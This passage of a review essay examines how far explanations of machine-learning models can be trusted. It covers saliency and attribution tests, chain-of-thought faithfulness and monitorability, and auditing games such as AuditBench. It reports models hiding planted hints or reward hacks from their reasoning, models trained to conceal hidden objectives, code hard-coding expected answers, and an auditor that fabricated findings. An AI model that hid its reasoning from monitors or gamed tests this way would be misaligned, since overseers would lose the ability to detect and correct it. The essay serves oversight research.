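Integrated Gradients, another popular method, had a less obvious problem. After the researchers randomised several layers, its map still showed the shape of the bird, although the positive and negative scores were in the wrong places. The method multiplies a gradient-based quantity by the difference between each pixel and a reference image, which is often black. With a black reference, black pixels score zero, so a white digit on a black background shows up whatever the network has learned. Someone looking at the map could easily mistake it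 for a sensible explanation.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed had performed very well on other measures of quality. This is a reason to use more than one test.

The original tests may have been too harsh on some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. In a picture of one bird, an outline of the bird and a faithful map can look similar. The researchers therefore used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, highlighting the right object and giving a visibly different map for a random network. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a method could respond to every change in a network and still describe the network wrongly.

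### The impossibility theorems

People often use feature attributions to predict how a model's output would change if an input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether using less of her credit would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of methods cannot be relied on to answer such questions, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used.

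The theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for some reference cases:

*sum of scores = output for this case − average output for the reference cases*

A method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have got on its own. Both properties sound desirable, and people often cite them as reasons to trust these methods.

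Suppose two models score applicants only on the percentage of their available credit that they are using. Both models give 90 points to the reference case, an applicant using 10%. Model A subtracts one point for each additional percentage point, so an applicant using 40% gets 60. Model B subtracts two points for each additional percentage point up to 30%, where the score is 50, and then adds one point for each percentage point above that, so the applicant using 40% also gets 60.

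| Credit in use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference case) | 90 | 90 |
| 30% | 70 | 50 |
| 35% | 65 | 55 |
| 40% (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |

There is only one input, so completeness requires its attribution score to be 60 − 90 = −30 under both models. The applicant learns that her credit use lowered her score by 30 points, and she pays off some of her debt, bringing her use down to 35%. Her score rises by five points under model A and falls by five under model B. Linearity extends the example to models with many inputs, because such a model may use only one of them.

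Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any two ways a model might behave near a given case. Let *s* be the user's chance of being right about a model in which paying off credit helps, and *t* her chance of being right about one in which it hurts. If she has only the attribution to go on, then in the worst case

*s + t ≤ 1*

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees her nothing better than a coin toss.

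The theorems require inputs that can vary more or less continuously and some reference cases outside the range of changes the user is asking about. They also require a type of model flexible enough to behave in different ways outside that range. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The plain gradient is also reliable for very small changes, although paying off five percentage points of credit may not be small enough.

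The worst case may be rare, since training might never produce a model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at how often the methods fail. In one very simple family of curves, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, moved individual inputs up and down by as much as a tenth of their range, and compared the effect on the output with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, including the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was hard because the researchers changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel rarely matters much.

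The value of −30 correctly measures how far the applicant's credit use moved her score from the reference case. Treating it as a forecast of what would happen if she changed her credit use is a mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the exact question and then answering it by running the model many times with different inputs. Like a stress test, this method works only for questions that someone has thought of.

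*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also shows a method can avoid the problem by scoring groups of inputs together, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from giving each input its own score.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

In 2022 Krishna and colleagues applied several explanation methods to the same trained models. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), the methods often gave substantially different attributions, and practitioners had no reliable way to choose between them.

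Schuster and Boge point out that several explanation methods can agree and all be wrong. For example, two methods that both trace the outline of a bird in a picture will agree about any network given that picture. Schuster and Boge therefore want people to count agreement between methods in an explanation's favour only after each method has been shown to give consistent explanations in relevantly similar cases.

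Thackshanaramana kept the explanation method the same and varied the model. He trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and used SHAP to explain the cases in which all five gave the same answer. For each pair of models, he compared how SHAP ranked the inputs. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 for pairs of a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

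The differences affected inputs that people care about. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated high-risk, boosted trees gave the most weight to prior convictions, while logistic regression gave the most to age. In an income dataset, sex was consistently among the top three inputs for logistic regression but not for boosted trees. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore question one model and pass the other, even though both gave the same people the same predictions.

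These results are consistent with every attribution being faithful, since the Rashomon effect allows faithful explanations of different models to differ. Logistic regression was also slightly less accurate overall, at 79%, than the other models, at about 82%. It would be a mistake to treat an attribution for one model as a fact about the defendants.

The explanation method may also have caused some of the disagreement. When Thackshanaramana repeated the analysis on five datasets with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each case, the gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The type of model does not explain all of the disagreement, since 34% of neural network pairs also disagreed substantially.

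He relies most on an experiment in which two XGBoost models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, received identical attributions. But he used default settings, under which XGBoost makes no random choices, so the two models were probably identical.

### Whether stated reasoning mentions the hint

A chain of thought is easier to read than a list of scores, but it can leave out what decided the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The models wrote out reasons for their wrong answers, but only one of the 426 explanations the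 researchers read mentioned the bias.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%. When the hint was an answer the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

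The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded a particular wrong answer. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

These rates describe models from 2025 answering multiple-choice questions. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so the experiments don't refute Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model has to write out long and difficult plans. They do show that a chain of thought can look sensible throughout and still omit the reason that decided the answer. This kind of test can only catch omissions of a reason the researchers planted, so a model that mentions the hint may still have left out something else.

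People who monitor a model for misbehaviour do not need a complete account of its reasoning. They need the text to reveal one particular thing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, measures this by giving the reasoning to a monitor and multiplying two rates:

*score = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases cleared*

A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Some tests plant a hint or otherwise change the prompt, while others check whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test. The researchers found they could raise the score by asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about those too.

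### Why written reasoning may become less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two proxies for how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. One is how well the model solves problems without writing out any reasoning. The better it does, the less it needs to write down. The other is controllability, or how well the model can change its written reasoning when told to. A model that can do this on request might also be able to keep something out of the text.

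The study found that models were better at solving problems silently when their base model, which had only learned to predict text, had lower perplexity, meaning its predictions were less uncertain. Some changes to a network's design also improved silent problem-solving. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability.

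OpenAI calls both measures "imperfect proxies", but concludes that together they are evidence that models get harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. Lowering perplexity is one of developers' main goals, so this effect would be hard to avoid. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence for the same link and asks all leading companies to publish their figures.

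The case based on controllability is weaker. An earlier OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, gave 13 models instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The leading models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were failing, but they continued to fail. Larger models did somewhat better. In one small open model, controllability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

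That is the opposite of what reinforcement learning can do according to the November study. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the model and the training, but then neither is a safe basis for predicting what the next model will do. The earlier study also acknowledges that obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in. An ideal test would check whether a model with bad aims of its own could hide them from a monitor.

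More direct evidence points the same way. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a drop in monitorability. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Selecting explanations for their looks

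Plausibility and faithfulness often go together when nobody has interfered with them, because a faithful account of a model that reasons sensibly will usually look sensible. Selecting explanations for how they look can break this connection, since it can make them look better without making them more accurate.

Suppose a developer has a faulty model and tries five explanation methods on it, each with a 30% chance of producing an unfaithful picture that looks sensible. If the results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one picture will look sensible (1 − 0.7⁵). A developer who shows a customer only the best-looking picture may honestly believe that the other four methods failed. The customer should give that picture much less weight than one from a method chosen in advance. The same kind of selection can happen across a whole field. Adebayo and colleagues remark that visual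 appeal often guided the researchers who designed saliency methods, which helps explain how a method close to an edge detector became popular.

Training can apply the same pressure far more strongly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. A small training run, which was not part of any released model, put pressure on the text of the model's reasoning. Google counted reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%.

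Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training pressure on the reasoning text probably caused the drop in mentions.

Optimising an explanation does not always have this effect, because the result depends partly on what the developer rewards. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models when their reasoning was informative about their output, without asking any reader or monitor to approve of the text. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But text can be informative about an output without describing how the model reached it, as when a chain of thought simply states the answer in advance.

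People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, as studies cited by Adebayo and colleagues have shown.

### From a faithful explanation to the world

Suppose that a model is accurate and that its explanation is perfectly faithful. It may seem to follow that the explanation shows how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it does not. They describe a chain:

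*phenomenon ← model ← explanation*

The model approximates the phenomenon, and the explanation approximates the model. People check the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and the second by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Better predictions and more faithful explanations would not help, because neither check uses information about the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin apply the same argument to mechanistic interpretability. A detailed account of a network's internal computation contains more information than a feature attribution, but that information is still about the network rather than the phenomenon.

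A model that forecasts storms from a barometer in a coastal town might be nearly always right, and its explanation might correctly show that it relies on the barometer reading. The barometer responds to changes in air pressure, which also help produce storms, but it does not cause storms itself. If someone carried it up a mountain, the reading would drop because air pressure falls with height, and the model would forecast a storm under a clear sky.

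Oh and Jin accept the reliabilist view that an accurate model can justify belief in its predictions even if it works quite differently from the world, but only for the population on which the model has been validated. The coastal record therefore doesn't justify trusting the model on the mountain, and neither does the explanation on its own. A forecaster can foresee the failure only by combining the explanation with what she already knows about air pressure.

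Oh and Jin think that in scientific discovery, a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest a hypothesis but cannot establish it. Scientists still need support from existing theory, from similar systems they already understand, or from experiments on the phenomenon itself. Predicting that a model will stay reliable in new conditions also requires other evidence, because an explanation can show which pattern the model depends on but not whether that pattern will last.

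The doctors in the pneumonia project had such evidence about asthma, but nobody had it for the jump in risk at age 86. A doctor at another hospital could not have learned from the model's curve whether her patients' risk would also jump at that age.

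## Whether explanations expose faults that tests miss

Someone who uses an explanation to check a model needs it to expose faults she would otherwise have missed. Researchers have published cases in which explanations seem to have done this, and have also planted faults in models to see whether explanations reveal them.

### The copyright tag on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image and adds up weighted evidence from them. Averaged over 20 kinds of object, the older model scored 60.0% at ranking pictures of an object above other pictures, and the network scored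 72.1%. On horses the two were almost equal, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

The researchers then made heat maps with a feature attribution method that passes a model's output back through its calculations and divides it among the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

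To check, the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture. The older model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model's answer changed from car to horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat map because they directly show how the tag affects the output.

The held-out test could not have exposed the fault, because its pictures had the same tags. Horse pictures from another source probably would have lowered the older model's score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues expect it to miss horses in real use. But a lower score would not have shown that the tag was the cause. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding competitions, and the model also relied on the hurdles, so it might also have failed on new pictures because they had no hurdles.

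Tests of behaviour can expose faults like this one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude, because the fault went unnoticed for a decade, that analysing a model by observing its behaviour "does not work". The tags were visible to anyone who looked through the horse pictures, and the edits that confirmed the fault were themselves tests of behaviour. Lapuschkin and colleagues name such models after Clever Hans, a horse whose apparent understanding of spoken questions was also disproved by a test. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, he was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

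In another of their examples, a network played a pinball video game better than people do, but its heat maps gradually stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers went back to the games and saw that the network never used the flippers. It scored by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. They admit that an observer could have worked this out by watching, but think it would have taken many more games, so the explanation mostly saved time.

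### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that could accurately detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that recent such models relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease, and failed at new hospitals. The way researchers had collected the training data made such shortcuts likely, since a model could predict the diagnosis partly by recognising where an image came from, as the pneumonia network did.

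Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers first tested their models on new datasets, saw the performance drop, and then used saliency maps to find out why. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers also edited images by hand to see how the output changed. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, lists patient positioning as another shortcut.

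So data from another source revealed that something was wrong, and the explanation helped to locate it. A developer can crop out a text marker once she knows about it, but can do little with a lower score alone. DeGrave and colleagues add that testing a model on another hospital's data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. For example, if two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a model that recognises the position will do well at both.

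Heat maps can miss such problems too. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a model by Bassi and Attux whose maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered potentially important, but experiments showed that the dataset had biased the model.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the Covid-19 images in a dataset from the rest, a diagnostic model could use the same property as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. The method finds only properties that someone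 has built a classifier for, but it can detect differences in sharpness, which few people would spot on a heat map because sharpness isn't confined to one part of the image.

### What published cases cannot show

Cases like the horse tag prove that explanations can expose a fault that the usual test misses, but they don't show how often this happens. Suppose 100 teams each have a model with a hidden shortcut, and explanations reveal it to ten of them. Those ten may publish what they found. The other 90 don't know they have anything to report, so a reader of the literature sees ten successes and no failures.

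Lapuschkin and colleagues report that their neural network also had a fault, which they missed at first. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the software added at the edges to make each picture square. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. They found it only when they used a program that groups similar heat maps, which separated out the aeroplane pictures with the blue strips. The explanations were the same both times, so whether they exposed the fault depended on how people searched them.

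Tests can expose faults without any explanation of the model, but someone has to think of the test. Lee and colleagues discuss models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When researchers showed such models only one of the two sentences, the models could still often give the right answer, so they must have been using a shortcut. Lee and colleagues say that people often discover such problems "by chance or intuition", and they hope that better explanations could replace the guesswork.

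### Shortcuts planted in image models

Researchers need models with known faults to measure how often explanations miss them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

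The researchers applied 15 attribution methods and measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the background. On their scale, identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score close to 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. So an examiner who knew to look at the background could see that most of the maps highlighted it.

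Another planted fault was harder to see. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures and compared the heat maps for those pictures with maps from a network that had learned the right labels. The maps had similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99, so they would not have helped anyone find the wrong labels.

An examiner usually doesn't know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed experiments to reflect this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one, they pasted a hospital tag onto every X-ray of a child's hand in the youngest of five age groups and trained a network to estimate bone age. In others, the planted signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background, and they repeated the work with knee X-rays and pictures of dog breeds. They called a network faulty if adding the signal to other pictures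 changed its answer to the group that had the signal in training more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then made heat maps of tagged pictures for both kinds of network and compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The numbers measure similarity to that ideal map, not detection rates.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays: faulty, sound | Knee X-rays: faulty, sound | Dog breeds: faulty, sound |
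|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The encouraging scores for the faulty networks are weak evidence that the maps can expose a fault, because the maps often highlighted the tag even when the network was not using it. For the dog pictures, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the network was sound, so an examiner who saw a bright tag on one of these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for both faulty and sound networks. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

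The researchers also simulated an examiner who sees only pictures without the tag. They compared heat maps of these pictures from faulty and sound networks, reasoning that if the maps looked the same, nothing would alert her. For Guided Backpropagation the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, which is fairly high. For the other three methods it was 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. They still conclude that the methods fail when the examiner does not know about the tag. The differences would not alert her, because she would normally have no sound network to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

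The 2022 experiments covered two other kinds of explanation. The first, TCAV, measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it could not detect a tag that nobody had thought to test for. The second ranks the training pictures by their influence on an answer. It helped only if the examiner asked about a tagged picture.

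Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The researchers warned half the groups about possible shortcuts. Among people without a warning, those who saw no explanation gave both the faulty and the sound model a median rating of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3. Adebayo and colleagues rightly note that this small drop falls short of rejecting the faulty model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave it a 2.

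*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the examiner does not know the shortcut, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some types may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A statistical difference between explanations of faulty and sound models is evidence that the explanations contain a clue, but an examiner with a single model still has to notice it.

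### Auditing games

Language models can have faults such as hidden objectives. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people, who have not been told what it is, to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic held in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacks and to conceal this objective when questioned.

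Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their tools included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and ways of tricking the model into revealing its objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. Because it lacked both the weights and the data, its failure does not show which mattered more.

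One technique from this game requires no access to the model's internals: the auditor asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in its replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can play the same one twice. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models for AI agents to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, some more strongly than others.

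The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
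| Completing replies that begin with set words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only question the model, though in unusual ways. They did no better than ordinary chat without the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts. The best tool also had an advantage with models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those models had learned about their behaviour from raw text, so asking them to continue raw text probably brought some of it back.

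Tools that read or change internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points with models that had the stronger training against confession. This is disappointing because people most want inspection for models that conceal their behaviour well.

One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with each of two questioning tools. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating. The adjustment for honesty made models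 report faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

These results come from one fairly small agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that more capable agents may depend less on help such as prompts from a second model. Newer tools have also done better. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that makes a model report behaviours it learned in training, and finds that it beats every other method on AuditBench. An auditor needs the model's weights to attach the add-on, but then only has to read the model's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents descriptions of a model's internal activity, produced by their autoencoders. On a different benchmark, with one deliberately misaligned model, these agents did better than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed even without the training data.

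The descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce can be wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. They developed changes that improved the results and reduced false claims. Every score rose early in the autoencoders' training, but longer training could lower some of them. A developer who kept training to get more accurate reconstructions could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

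### How far the games resemble real audits

AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. In a real audit, someone has to decide whether there is a fault at all. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that an auditing agent rewarded for concerning findings learned to fabricate them. They kept false alarms low only by also training it on models with no planted behaviour, which made up half of the training in their best version.

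Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a model before and after such training. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such a clear difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

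Questioning may depend on how much a model's written reasoning already reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions, and measured how often each model's chain of thought openly used the bias. The more often it did, the more often an agent found the bias by questioning alone, with a correlation of 0.79. If written reasoning becomes less informative, as Lindsey fears, questioning's lead on AuditBench may shrink.

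This evidence doesn't show how inspection compares with searching the training data. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists questioning, inspection and training-data searches as the three main families of auditing methods, but the agents on AuditBench could not search the training data. Outside auditors often can't either, because companies rarely share it.

### Finding a fault or confirming a suspicion

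Heat maps revealed the horse tag to researchers who did not suspect it, but the experiments suggest that they rarely reveal the planted hospital tag. Much of the difference may come from which pictures the examiner sees. A fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so someone who looked at heat maps for ten random ones would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1% of the pictures had a tag, the chance would be about 10%. In the experiment with untagged pictures, it was zero.

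A readable model avoids this problem because its rules apply to every case and a person can read all of them. The doctors in the pneumonia project could learn about the asthma rule without picking out an asthmatic patient. A heat map or a description of internal activity covers one case at a time, so the examiner has to choose the right case, and she may need to suspect the fault already.

Someone with a specific suspicion about a model can often test it without an explanation, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the horse tag onto the car. Explanations are therefore most valuable for suggesting what to test. Sheshadri and colleagues say that it is easy to check a hypothesis about a model but hard to think of the right one. An explanation clearly supplied the hypothesis in the case of the horse tag, and the sparse autoencoder did so in some of the runs about AI regulation.

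More often, something other than an explanation first raised the suspicion of a fault. The Covid-19 models had already failed on new data when the researchers made their heat maps. The incidents Lindsey's team investigates also begin with misbehaviour that people have already noticed. In such cases the explanation helps researchers find the cause of a known failure, which is valuable for repairing a model but is little evidence of whether a model with no known failures is reliable.

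## Whether people judge models better when shown explanations

A faithful explanation can contain a clue to a fault in the model, but the clue helps only if readers notice it and trust the model less. An early experiment suggested that people do this well, but later, larger experiments have been much less encouraging.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the attribution method LIME. To explain why a model calls a picture a wolf, LIME works in three steps:

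1. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
3. It fits a linear model that predicts those probabilities from which patches are visible. The weights of this linear model are the explanation.

The linear model may use only a few patches, and LIME chooses its weights to minimise

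*sum over copies of: similarity to the original × (model's output − linear model's output)²*

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 for the full picture, about 0.2 whenever the snow is hidden, and about 0.9 when only the animal is hidden. The snow then gets a weight of about 0.7 and the animal a weight near zero. LIME can describe a model only in terms of the parts of the picture that LIME hides. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches could explain.

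"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether explanations expose a bad model. The model was deliberately trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Ten students said they trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

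The share of students who approved an unreliable model fell from 37% to 11% after they saw explanations, as it should if explanations help people judge reliability. But the students never judged a sound model, so we don't know how many would have rejected one after seeing its explanations. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and a second look may have helped by itself.

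Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did include a better model. Two classifiers sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. One relied on incidental words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages but 57.3% on a new collection of websites. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the held-out messages and 69.0% on the websites, so anyone choosing by the held-out test would have picked the worse classifier.

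Online workers with no expertise in machine learning read both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents. They were good at picking the better classifier, especially when software had selected a varied set of documents. This is better evidence that explanations help people judge models than the husky study, because the explanations corrected a mistake that the usual test would have caused. But the task was fairly easy, because the workers knew that one classifier was better and the worse one relied on words that obviously had nothing to do with religion.

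### Pricing apartments with a readable model

In these experiments, a separate method produced the explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) instead tested a readable model, so the explanation was certain to be faithful. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Its simplest version started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

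In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which everyone would see the same predictions in nearly every case, so differences between the groups could come only from how the model was presented.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow it more closely, because the model was more accurate than the people using it.

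The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who had seen a formula could predict the model's output, but they corrected the price less than people who had not seen one (p = 0.003).

The result held up in a second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth. In a third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting mistakes, but only among those who received no warning. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't.

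These are large experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, and they are good evidence that a faithful and simple explanation does not automatically make people better at catching a model's mistakes. They don't establish that formulas usually make people worse at it, because they cover only one model and a few unusual apartments.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

People with professional knowledge might judge models better than online workers do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

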